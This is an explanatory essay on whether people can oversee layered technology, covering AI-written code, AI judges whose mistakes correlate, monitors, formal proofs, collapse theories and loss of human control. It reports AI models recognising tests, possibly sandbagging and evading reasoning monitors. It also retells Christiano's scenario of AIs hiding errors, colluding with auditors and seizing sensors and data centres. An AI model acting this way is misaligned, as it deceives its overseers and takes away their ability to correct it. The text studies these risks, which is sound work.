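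Liu (2026) criticised the Bun rewrite, arguing that nobody should run code in production that they don't understand, because they won't know where to start looking when a fault appears. Sumner replies in effect that his team does understand it. Each Rust file closely follows a Zig file, so anyone who knew the old program can find their way around the new one. He also read a lot of the code side by side with the original and checked that Claude's reviews were catching real differences.

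Sumner's answer fits Naur's account of programming, because the programmers' theory of the design still applies if the design stays the same, even though a machine wrote every line. It is a good answer for the first months after a translation. But as agents keep changing the code, the developers' knowledge of the Zig version will become less useful, and they will have to learn the new version by reading and changing it themselves.

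Some software has no earlier human-written version to fall back on. In *Harness engineering*, OpenAI describes a program that its Codex agent began from an empty folder. Five months later, it had about a million lines of code, and three engineers had merged roughly 1,500 sets of changes. Codex also wrote the first version of the agents' instructions for working on the program. This example shows that a few people can direct the building of a very large program without writing it, but not whether they could find a serious fault in it if Codex were unavailable. Testing that would measure their understanding better than any complexity score.

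Being able to switch languages so quickly does reduce one kind of dependence. Willison quotes the software engineer Mitchell Hashimoto, who argued that choosing a programming language used to lock a project in, and that Bun could now probably move to any language in a week or two. But a team that counts on doing this depends on having a model good enough for the job. Fable itself was unavailable for a time in mid-2026 because of US export controls, as Gergely Orosz notes in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*

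Orosz thinks that other teams could repeat the Bun rewrite if they had a motivated engineer who knew the program very well, an extremely thorough set of tests and enough money. Many of the systems that most need replacing have neither the engineer nor the tests. Van Deursen, in *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, called it "dangerously naive" to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernise several million lines of code in months. He was thinking partly of governments and banks, whose leaders would love to believe it. The Bun rewrite shows that the pace is possible. But if a bank's program is 40 years old and the people who wrote it have retired, the people now responsible for it must work out what it does and write tests for it before they can tell whether a translation is correct.

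## Can AI systems reliably check other AI systems?

People use AI to supervise AI partly because AI systems can produce too much work, or work too quickly, for people to check. A bank that used AI to translate a 40-year-old program would probably need AI to review the result too, because its staff could not read so much new code. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) describes an online shop whose AI revises its pricing strategy every hour. Managers who look at it once a day can only approve decisions that have already taken effect. Some work may also become too difficult for people to judge. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) expects this to happen when highly capable systems take on high-stakes tasks.

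Companies usually combine several kinds of checker, most of which are AI models themselves. A filter reads requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. An automated reviewer checks an AI agent's planned actions, such as code changes, and approves or rejects them. An automated auditor tests a whole model, often by staging conversations designed to elicit misbehavior and grading what the model does.

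Liu and Xu describe a "control paradox" in which adding technology to control AI may make the whole system more complex, which can weaken people's control. People add monitoring and explanation tools to supervise a model that nobody understands, but these tools may become black boxes too. Explanation tools can also contradict one another, and a supervisor who can't tell which is right may give up and follow the AI's advice. Connections between systems weaken control further, because a person may control one system while others that share data with it act on their own.

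Liu and Xu argue for the paradox without measuring it, and it need not always hold. People can benefit from a checker they don't understand, just as patients benefit from drugs whose mechanism is unknown, provided somebody has tested how often the checker is right. The checker also has to catch the particular mistakes that the supervised model makes, which a good average score doesn't guarantee. A checker built in much the same way as the model may miss those mistakes.

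### Do different models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. It looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two good models will agree on many right answers. Among 71 models on one set of questions, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

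Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company shared more mistakes than models from different companies. More accurate models also shared more mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. When one model grades another, it marks a wrong answer correct if it made the same mistake itself, and marks a right answer wrong if a stronger model avoided that mistake. In the study, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. An older model may therefore be a poor judge of the newer one it is supposed to supervise.

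Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity called CAPA, which allows for the agreement one would expect from accuracy alone:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 90% of four-option questions right. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on 81% of questions and both would choose the same wrong answer on about 0.3%, so chance agreement is about 81.3%. If they actually agree on 90% of the questions, CAPA is about 0.46. A score of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. The full measure also uses each model's confidence in each option.

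The researchers then asked nine models to mark other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family as correct, compared with 67% for a larger Llama model, although the small model had scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model 51%. Marking can therefore be unfair even when no model judges its own work.

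Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with similarly accurate models from other developers. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were. Question difficulty explains little of this trend. Accurate models may fail only on the trickiest questions, where one wrong answer is especially tempting, but similarity rose only slightly on harder questions. The study could not establish the cause, and it used only multiple-choice questions and models that are now old.

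Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same problem in much newer models. They asked judges to choose the better of two responses and compared the choices with trusted labels. If *n* judges have an average correlation of *ρ* between their errors, their votes contain about as much information as those of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies, *ρ* was 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges.

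| Judges | Average accuracy of one judge | Accuracy of majority vote | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 70.5% | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 93.3% | 1.4 |
| Those three plus three Gemini models | 89% | 90.0% | 1.9 |
| Those six plus the five small models | 78% | 91.5% | 3.8 |

If the three judges in the second row had made their mistakes independently, their majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time, but it was barely more accurate than one judge alone. With these figures, when one judge is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time, so adding a second judge would catch only about 40% of the first one's mistakes. Adjusting for each item's difficulty for the small models barely changed the correlation.

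Adding the small models to the six larger ones made their combined vote more accurate, but the vote of the best three was still more accurate. On a second test, where the leading models did much worse, the vote of all eleven was the most accurate. Weak but different judges therefore seem most useful where the strong ones are unreliable.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine AI judges from seven model families on questions about short texts and found that they were equivalent to only two to two and a half independent judges. On one set of questions, when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included questions on which people disagreed, so some of the judges' "mistakes" may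 be defensible.

Voting helps even less when one model is much better than the rest. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but voting did not reliably select it.

Software written by AI has the same problem. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which programs written by twelve models failed the same tests far more often than they would have by chance, much like the students' programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Voting among five of the programs gave less than half the improvement that voting among independent programs would have given.

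Running the same model several times helps least. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 among Qwen3 judges on one test. At a correlation of 0.95, five judges provide about as much information as 1.04 independent judges. Even so, copies of Claude caught real faults in one another's code during the Bun rewrite. Reviewing finished code is a different task from writing it, but a reviewer may still share the writer's misunderstanding of what the code should do.

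Some reported correlations between AI models' errors are less alarming than they look. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies. But when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster will have given it a low probability, so even excellent forecasters working separately would have correlated errors.

### What can automated checkers judge?

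AI does well at safety research when a test can show whether a fix works. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of five AI agents up to 48 hours to reduce a particular failure in a small language model. The ten failures they tested included deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs and giving in to tricks that bypass safety training. An agent proposed a training method, described it in a short paper, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score. For all ten failures, the best-scoring method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen, and the methods chosen for further testing still worked on larger models.

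The researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, while the human participants closed 20%. The comparison favors the agents, because the participants could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

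The experiment is also a good example of layered checking. One monitor read each method's code and rejected forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions. Another checked that the agent's paper accurately described the code. The first monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents, so it may have missed whatever they overlooked. But the operating system also kept the hidden test out of the agents' reach, which would work even if the monitor and the agents had all the same blind spots. Choosing good tests still mattered, because when agents tried to improve their score on only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others.

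Models do much worse at judging research when no test can settle the answer. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced safety researchers rated research proposals written by AI, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals, all with scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale and ratings the researchers felt confident about. The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human expert and 50% for guessing. The margin of error was about 10 percentage points, and almost no model was clearly better than chance.

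Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents. This suggests that a model can be good at carrying out tasks without being good at judging research proposals. However, 92 pairs are too few to rank the models reliably.

TASTE measures agreement with experts, not whether a proposal would succeed, and the experts' estimated agreement with one another before discussion was only 53%. A model could therefore do badly on it and still have useful judgement. *SoundnessBench* (2026) found that models were persistently too optimistic about whether machine-learning proposals had sound methods, and a checker with this bias would approve too many proposals.

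AI models are also harder to check because, unlike a relay on a power line, they may behave differently when tested. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic's models sometimes recognised tests and changed their behaviour. Anthropic thinks this may happen more often than researchers realise. It also warns that a model could deliberately do worse on a test, perhaps to improve its chances of deployment or to face less monitoring. The blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

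Outside evaluators can check a company's safety claims, but they rely on much of the same evidence as the company. In October, METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI models, published a *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The section covers the danger that models might pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or training. That is a weak basis for long-term confidence, because companies are working to make models more capable. METR was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence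 suggested.

### Proofs that a small program can check

If every AI checker needs another AI to check it, the chain never ends. The researcher Paul Christiano has imagined a future in which automated auditors need auditing themselves. One way to end the chain is with something so simple that people can trust it directly.

Machine-checked proofs do this for mathematics and for some properties of software:

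1. People write down exactly what they want to prove, in a formal language that a computer can read.
2. An AI model searches for a proof, using any method it likes.
3. A small program checks that every step follows from the rules of logic, and rejects the proof if any step does not.

A small program can check a formal proof written by an AI. A faulty proof will fail the check even if the AI is opaque, careless or dishonest, so people need to trust only the checker and the statement they asked the AI to prove. In Lean, a widely used proof system, the checker is small enough for experts to read, and programmers have written separate versions to check its results.

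thezvi mentions a Lean proof, produced with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that dates from 1859. Mathematicians can judge a proof like this without following Claude's reasoning. They run the checker, read the statement and its definitions, and confirm that the proof uses no extra assumptions.

Software is harder to check because somebody has to write down what the program should do. Suppose a company asks an AI for a sorting program and a proof that its output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, since an empty list has no items out of order. The company also needed to require that the output contain every item in the input. The checker cannot detect this omission because it only checks that the proof is valid for the requirement it was given.

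Some important requirements are easy to state formally. Trying to prove that CrowdStrike's program never tried to read an item that did not exist would have exposed the defect behind the 2024 outage. But Boeing could not have used a logical formula to find out how quickly a startled crew would recognise an MCAS failure. The Mars Polar Lander's software worked as specified, so proving that it met its specification would not have saved the lander. Nobody knows how to write requirements such as "be honest" or "propose good research" in a formal language. Proofs are therefore much better for checking some AI outputs than for showing that an AI model is safe.

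### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers instead try to work out what happens inside a model, so that people depend less on judging it by its answers. A language model consists largely of simple units called neurons, each of which combines many numbers into one. Researchers have generally thought that a single neuron mixes unrelated concepts, which would make studying one neuron alone almost useless.

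Even if researchers managed to understand most neurons individually, they would still be far from knowing what the model will do. Suppose that 90% of neurons each had one main function, and that a behaviour depended on 20 neurons picked at random. The chance that all 20 had one main function would be only about 12%. If researchers did understand all 20, they might still not understand the combined effect, for the same reason that Perrow's operators could be confused by a combination of small faults they understood separately.

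Large models also have far too many neurons for people to describe by hand. If researchers use AI to write the descriptions, they face the control paradox again, because the AI's descriptions may be convincing but wrong. But researchers can test a description by experiment. If certain neurons help a model recognise when it is being tested, switching them off should change how the model behaves in tests. Anyone can compare the model's behaviour before and after, whether a person or an AI suggested the explanation. The result still covers only the situations the researchers tried, and the model may have other ways of recognising a test.

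## Could the cycle end in collapse or a loss of human control?

If people come to depend on layers of technology they cannot fully check, the cycle could end in collapse or in a loss of human control. In a collapse, the layers stop doing their job, either because they use more resources than they return or because many of them fail together. Control is lost if the layers keep working but people no longer direct them. A society close to collapse would probably see rising resource use and worsening breakdowns, whereas one that was losing control might see its results improve year after year.

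### Tainter on the cost of solving problems

In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), Joseph Tainter tried to explain why Rome, the Maya and other societies collapsed. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, he used "complexity" to mean a society's size, its number of specialised roles and its variety of ways to organise things. People add officials, institutions and technology to solve problems, and each addition needs labour and energy for as long as it lasts. *Social complexity and sustainability* (Tainter, 2006) traces complexity to successful problem solving, so his theory does not depend on anyone being foolish.

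People tend to use the easiest solutions first, so later ones achieve less for the same effort. In a chapter published by the Schumacher Center for a New Economics, Tainter proposes that the benefits of further investment in complexity eventually decline, "at first gradually, then with accelerated force". Safeguards can follow the same pattern. In the earlier calculation with shared causes of failure, a third layer added almost no protection.

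Naked Capitalism's *Is a Tainter Style Collapse in Our Future* (2011) gives two reasons why diminishing returns on complexity can lead to collapse, rather than just being a reason to stop adding more. A society that spends everything on running costs has no reserve for emergencies, and each emergency it survives leaves it weaker for the next. Its members also get less for what they pay, until a simpler arrangement looks just as good. In Tainter's account of Rome, conquest at first paid for itself with plunder. Once expansion stopped, the empire had to support its army and officials from taxes, and emperors put less and less silver in the coins to cover the shortfall.

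Tainter and his colleagues looked for the same pattern in modern research by examining three million patents, in a study Gilbert describes in *The End of Invention?*. In the mid-1970s, one person or a small group commonly applied for a patent. Since then, the average team has grown much larger and the number of patents per inventor has fallen steeply. Tainter concluded that, barring unforeseen developments, innovation is becoming "either unproductive or unaffordable".

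Economists at Stanford and MIT found a similar trend in computer chips. According to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), keeping up the usual pace of improvement took 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Research productivity was falling by about 6.8% a year. At that rate, the number of researchers has to double roughly every ten years to keep progress steady.

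Teschler points out in *Are engineers really becoming less innovative?* that patents are a questionable measure of invention. A patent that took ten people may be worth far more than one that took two. Santa Fe Institute's *The language of invention* (2015) reports that most new patents combine existing technologies, as they nearly always have, but also that fundamentally new technologies were appearing more slowly. José Lobo and Deborah Strumsky worked on both that study and, with Tainter, *Productivity of Invention*, so this is partly a disagreement about how to interpret the same kind of data.

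The chip figures are also less discouraging than they look, because they measure percentage growth. If the number of transistors in a given area doubles every two years, it grows about a millionfold in 40 years. The number of researchers grew 18-fold, so each one added far more transistors than before. *Innovation Complexity Tradeoff* (2025) makes a related point with an economic model in which complex ideas have more parts that can go wrong but can also reach a higher quality than simple ones.

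Tainter's theory is hard to test on ancient societies because nobody recorded, for example, what Rome gained from each added official. Invasion, disease and drought could also explain the collapses, and a defender can always reply that a society with better returns on complexity would have survived them. Tainter also accepts that a society can delay collapse, and Tainter (1995), in *Sustainability of Complex Societies*, names new energy supplies as part of the solution. AI might help in a similar way by supplying cheap researchers, or it might become another expensive layer of complexity. The theory gives a good reason to compare the resources each safeguard uses with what it adds, but it can't be used to tell how close a modern society is to collapse.

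### Manheim's fragile world hypothesis

In Tainter's account, societies collapse when they can no longer sustain their complexity. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, David Manheim, who studies catastrophic risk, describes a society that could collapse while it was still getting richer. He starts from the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compared invention to drawing balls from an urn and worried about a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Manheim argues that civilisation could also collapse as it accumulates useful technologies, none of which is dangerous alone. He suggests that if technological development continues indefinitely, systems will become so fragile that a shock big enough to bring them all down is almost certain.

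His simplest model is a system that needs every one of its *N* parts. If part *i* fails with probability *Fᵢ*, independently of the others, the chance that the system fails is

1 − (1 − *F*₁)(1 − *F*₂)…(1 − *F*ₙ)

If a system has 100 parts, each with a 0.1% chance of failing in a year, the chance that at least one fails that year is about 10%. With 1,000 such parts, it is about 63%.

Farming is one of Manheim's examples. A family farm once needed the family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and could often borrow from its neighbours when something went wrong. A modern farm may need satellite navigation, specialised chips and distant servers that control its irrigation. Decades ago, a dairy farm kept its supply records on paper, but now the farmer may not know how much feed to buy if the ordering software stops.

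Manheim thinks that collapse would require three further things:

1. People depend on complex systems that they cannot replace with simpler ones.
2. Failures are rare enough that people build far beyond what they could maintain or replace before one happens.
3. One failure sets off others, or many systems rely on the same thing.

An awkward consequence of the second requirement is that moderate spending on safety makes failures rarer, which gives people longer to build more complicated and more connected systems before the next failure. Companies also tend to spend less on reliability than would be best for society, because a company can lose no more than its own existence, however much damage its failure does to everyone else.

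Shared dependence is common and can surprise even people who have looked for it. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, car makers discovered that their suppliers of metallic paint all bought pigment from one factory, which had shut down. But a paint shortage is far less serious than the collapse of civilisation, and Manheim himself thinks the danger is probably not yet critical.

Manheim also lists ways his hypothesis could be wrong. New technology might favour sturdiness over efficiency in every critical system, society might become rich enough to afford large reserves easily, or people might get much better at finding hidden weaknesses. Computer networks already seem to be a counterexample, since their designers expect parts to fail and plan for it. Manheim replies that they plan only for the failures they expect. Microsoft's November outage fits this reply, because the company had planned for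 losing a few servers but not most of them.

Even so, "almost certain" is a weaker claim than it sounds when the time is unlimited. A constant 1 in 10,000 chance of collapse each year would also make collapse almost certain eventually, but the average wait would be 10,000 years. The important question is whether the yearly chance is rising, and how fast. Manheim gives plausible reasons why it might be rising, but doesn't measure it.

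### What counts as losing control?

People use "loss of control" for anything from a skidding truck to the end of human self-government. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts a narrow definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. One or more general-purpose AI systems must be operating outside anyone's control, and regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible. The difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible" is important because people can still plan a response if control can be regained.

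*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) uses a much broader definition, under which people are in control if they can set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People can therefore lose control without any AI gaining it, as would happen if a court received so much AI-generated fake evidence that its judges could no longer reliably decide cases.

Microsoft lost control of its email service for a day in November under the broad definition, but not under the narrow one, because ordinary software caused the failure and engineers repaired it. Carlucci and colleagues take a position between the two, listing the loss of human control over a company's own infrastructure or code among the outcomes an AI developer would find unacceptable, even if nobody outside the company noticed.

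Chin and colleagues say that losing control at a low level often does little harm to larger goals. A delivery company whose driver skids off the road can send another truck, but an earthquake that stops most of its drivers may stop the deliveries too. They also give the example of the *Titanic*, which could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments but not with five. With enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, most passengers would probably still have reached New York even though the crew had lost the ship.

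Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) likewise stress in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a spreading failure can branch, stop or reverse. It becomes harder to contain when it hampers the response, as when a power cut disables the phones that repair crews need. If each failure causes 0.8 further failures on average, and losing the phones raises that to 1.1, a cascade that would have died out keeps growing until nothing is left for it to disrupt.

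A failure that spreads is not necessarily irreversible. After the 2003 blackout, engineers restored most of the service within days. Sienicki and Sienicki add that even a long failure to recover does not prove that recovery is impossible. People lose control permanently only if they lose both their influence and every realistic way of getting it back. The many severe failures described in this reference are therefore not evidence that a system's failure can be permanent.

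### Christiano's story about perfect reports

In 2021 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano published a story in which the cycle ends in a loss of human control. AI runs factories, warehouses, shipping and construction, and soon designs them too. Investors rely on AI forecasts and AI audits. People can no longer tell whether a factory design is good, so they judge it by its results. Profits and bank balances rise, and in war games the enemy fails to capture American cities.

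Then some of the results turn out to be false. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to report earnings that don't exist. In one war game, the drones let the enemy take a city and corrupt the messages coming out of it so everything looks fine.

People fix each of these problems. They penalise an AI when they later discover a fraud, check on cities by satellite, and audit the auditors. If someone tampers with one camera, a hundred others will show it. The fixes work, and the world becomes safer and richer. When drones that nobody can trace begin to steal and kidnap, a new system of surveillance and liability stops them. People know the system works because the attacks stop, but they don't understand how it works.

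Eventually people can no longer understand the monitoring. Machines build the sensors, enforce the rules and investigate complaints. People train AI watchdogs to find dangers, but the watchdogs can always produce something frightening, and nobody can tell the real warnings from the false ones. Some auditors report that all is well, while more suspicious ones always report a problem they can't explain in terms people understand. For a while a country could still shut everything down, but doing so alone would make it militarily irrelevant.

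Throughout the story, the AI systems have learned to make sure that nobody records a problem. For years, the best way to do this is to prevent problems, but in the end taking over the sensors works better. Machines seize the data centres, replace the incoming records with ones that never show a fault, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. In Forster's story, by contrast, the committee admitted that the repair system had broken.

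Christiano (2023), in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, later explained how training might produce such behaviour. When people catch an AI hiding an error and penalise it, the AI may learn not to hide errors, or it may learn to hide them only when it won't be caught. Both lessons avoid the penalty, and he thought it unclear which an AI would learn. Each added sensor makes small deceptions riskier for the AI, but a deception that took control of all the sensors would never bring a penalty.

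Christiano did not offer the story as a forecast. In it, training AI to do what people want is somewhat harder than he expected, society is more competent, and the outcome is worse. He put the story at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these. The story also assumes that AI systems reliably pursue the goal of looking good to the people who judge them, although training could give them quite different goals. He also doubted that society would be so unified, and thought a complete mess, with widespread fraud and theft by AI, might well come much earlier.

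A slower shift to a world transformed by AI would also be much less frightening, because people would have more time to solve the problems. Christiano guessed that going from a slightly strange world to a transformed one would take 3 to 30 years, and he set his story near the fast end of that range.

Commenters asked why one AI wouldn't expose the others and collect a reward. Christiano answered that if an AI could explain the danger clearly, people would train AI systems to do so. The takeover would therefore require plans that didn't look clearly bad to people even when someone pointed out every catch. He called this one of the main ways the story was more pessimistic than his own expectations.

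Another commenter asked why all the AI systems seemed to be on the same side. Christiano said they weren't, and imagined the marketing systems of rival burger chains competing for customers. But many AI systems could gain from deceiving people in the same way, so they might all push towards that outcome even if they did not conspire. Asked why researchers did not use AI to improve the training, he said that in the story they did, but it was not enough.

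The story is useful because it shows how a series of fixes that each make sense could still end in catastrophe. The ending is its weakest part, because it requires satellites, cameras, records and human witnesses to fail almost together. In the 2023 talk, Christiano said that if the problem is real, clear experimental evidence will probably come first. Models that recognise tests and change their behaviour are a small part of that evidence, but they are far from being able to capture every sensor.

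### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control without deception or a takeover. Employers need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and culture needs people to create it. These needs give ordinary people influence even where their formal rights are weak. If AI does the work and produces most of the culture, and the companies that own it pay the taxes, institutions have less reason to serve people. Chin and colleagues summarise the result as an economy, a culture and a state that each follow their own incentives and drift away from what people want.

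Countries that live on oil revenue offer a rough comparison. Their governments depend less on taxpayers, and many are unresponsive to their citizens. But Norway, which already had strong institutions when it found oil, remained a democracy. This suggests that losing economic importance is dangerous for people with few protections, but does not necessarily lead to a loss of influence.

Critics doubt that the drift would continue if each person had an AI that served them faithfully, because it could warn them that they were losing influence and help them organise. People can also keep voting and owning property after they stop working, as pensioners do. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that delegation alone does not disempower people, since they may keep the right to decide, the ability to replace a system, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

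These replies weaken the argument but do not refute it. Faithful assistants could serve each person well and still leave everyone worse off, much as good navigation helps each driver but does not remove the traffic. Votes matter only if someone carries out the decisions. A bigger difficulty is that harmful disempowerment looks like ordinary delegation early on. One useful test is whether people still overrule or replace the systems they delegate to, and whether the service continues when they do.

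Chin and colleagues cite two objections to the idea of losing human control. One writer argues that humanity never had control and so cannot lose it, and another points out that control over others can be wrong, as in slavery. The first objection is too strong, because control comes in degrees. Nobody controls an economy completely, but a government that can change a tax has more control than one that can't.

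### What would make the cycle irreversible?

Four conditions run through these arguments:

1. People add layers faster than they come to understand them.
2. The layers share faults, so they can fail together.
3. Competition punishes anyone who pauses to fix the problem.
4. Nobody can afford a fallback.

Software gives some support for the claim that complexity grows faster than understanding. Code grew more complex in projects that adopted Cursor, and Anthropic's engineers ship far more code than they used to. But nobody has measured how fast understanding grows, and moving Bun to Rust reduced what its developers had to keep track of. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap between what AI can do and what people can control, but acknowledge that there is no agreed measure of either. They add that a widening gap may be safe for a while if people start with a large margin, and that a constant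 gap may already be too wide.

Operators also have to understand a problem in time to act on it. In *SoK*, a survey of 226 sources on AI in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) describe a "speed-oversight gap", in which AI acts faster than people can monitor, check and approve its actions. Operators may keep their formal authority but be unable to use it in practice. An AI that takes one action a second will take 300 while an operator spends five minutes making sense of an alert. This may not matter much if the actions are easy to undo, but it could be disastrous if they switch power lines or open valves. Thapa and colleagues therefore want operators to measure how long it takes to contain an incident, not just how long it takes for an alarm to sound.

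This gap is older than AI, since the worst of the 2003 blackout and the 2010 flash crash each took only minutes. But an automatic halt seems to have helped end the crash, so fast machines can also give people time to respond. Thapa and colleagues warn that AI might spread failures from one infrastructure to another, or that AI protection systems might amplify a disturbance, as the relay did in 2003. But they call the evidence sparse, and only 23 of their sources dealt with this kind of spread, compared with 157 on new abilities to attack and defend.

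Shared faults have the strongest evidence of the four, which comes from the students' programs, the AI judges and the CrowdStrike outage. Thapa and colleagues add that a flaw in one AI model could reach every operator that uses it. But in each of the real failures in this reference, plenty of people and equipment elsewhere kept working. Christiano's story could end as it does only if almost everything that could reveal the problem shared a fault.

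The evidence about competition is mixed. Attackers push companies to patch in a hurry, but the FAA, AWS and the stock exchanges have all paused when something went wrong. In each case, a single organisation or set of rules covered everyone who had to stop. Pausing would be much harder for rival armies, which have no such authority above them. Manheim cites the defence analyst Richard Danzig, who argued that competition pushes people out of automated decisions. Military competition is probably the most serious case, and the accidents in this reference provide the least evidence about it.

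Fallbacks decay, as airline pilots' radio navigation skills did. But many still work, though with drawbacks, like the paper records that some health workers used in November. An organisation can test its own fallback by switching off the automation for a day, but no such test exists for a whole economy.

These four conditions make one another more likely, so multiplying their separate probabilities would understate the chance of all four occurring, just as multiplying failure rates does for safeguards with shared causes of failure. Competition discourages companies from paying for fallbacks, and losing a fallback makes a pause more expensive. If each condition had a 50% chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be about 6%. If one cause produced them all, it could be close to 50%. Nobody has good estimates of these probabilities or of how closely the conditions are linked.

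### Reasons to doubt both endings

People have regained control of complex systems many times. Regulators changed nuclear plants after Three Mile Island, exchanges rewrote their trading halts, and flying became far safer as airliners gained automation. Chin and colleagues note that people often regain control once they repair the underlying fault. This record is good evidence against the idea that each new layer of technology brings people closer to disaster.

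Past recoveries are weaker evidence about a future in which AI also does the repairs. In most past failures, the people who made the repairs were partly outside the broken system, like the AWS engineers who restored the missing addresses by hand. If the same AI ran the service, diagnosed the fault and wrote the repair, fewer people would be able to step in. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that surviving past disasters does not guarantee recovery from future ones, but they do not suggest that permanent loss is inevitable.

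Visible failures also prompt correction, and Manheim's and Christiano's scenarios both depend on that correction stopping. In Manheim's argument, failures become too rare to warn people in time, and in Christiano's story, AI learns to hide them. The outages of November 2026 were frequent, public and embarrassing, so neither had happened there. A long run without outages would reassure customers more, but on Manheim's reasoning it could be a worse sign, unless someone was deliberately testing the systems to find out why there were none.

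Another objection is that AI may help people understand complex systems. Thapa and colleagues list uses such as summarising incidents, investigating odd readings and training operators. If AI made hidden weaknesses easy to find, one of the assumptions that Manheim says his hypothesis needs would be false. Christiano himself expected people to have longer to work on these problems, and to make much more progress, than in his story.

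But the people in his story have extremely good AI tutors and still fall behind, because the world changes faster than they can learn. An explanation is also useful only if somebody can verify it, and AI checkers often make the same mistakes as one another. If an AI had told Michael Eisen the two booksellers' pricing rules, he could have confirmed them with a calculator. Even a correct explanation of how a thousand such programs affect one another would take much more work to confirm.

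## How can the cycle be slowed or reversed?

Anyone choosing a remedy can ask whether it reduces or increases the number of things that must work, meaning those whose failure alone would stop the service or cause harm. If the owner of the flooded basement moved the office upstairs, the pump, battery, alarm and wireless network would matter much less. A second pump adds equipment, but either pump could then fail without causing a flood. However, a controller that switches between the pumps would be one more thing that must work.

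The test is crude because it doesn't account for how likely each part is to fail or how much harm the failure would cause. But it makes people consider removing parts, which they tend to overlook.

### Removing the hazard

In 1974 an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI, later developed what engineers now call inherently safer design. Engineers usually accept a hazard and add equipment to control it, but Kletz wanted them to first try to avoid the hazard. He called one lecture "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak". His methods included keeping less of a dangerous substance, replacing it with a safer one, and running the process at a lower temperature or pressure.

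His argument applies well to the disaster at Bhopal, India, in December 1984. Water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate at a pesticide plant, and about 40 tonnes of toxic gas escaped, killing thousands of people. The tank's refrigeration system was off, the flare meant to burn escaping gas was out of service, and the scrubber could not neutralise all the escaping gas. But the plant stored the chemical only for convenience. Workers made it in one step and could have used it immediately in the next. Some manufacturers later redesigned their processes to use the chemical as fast as they made it.

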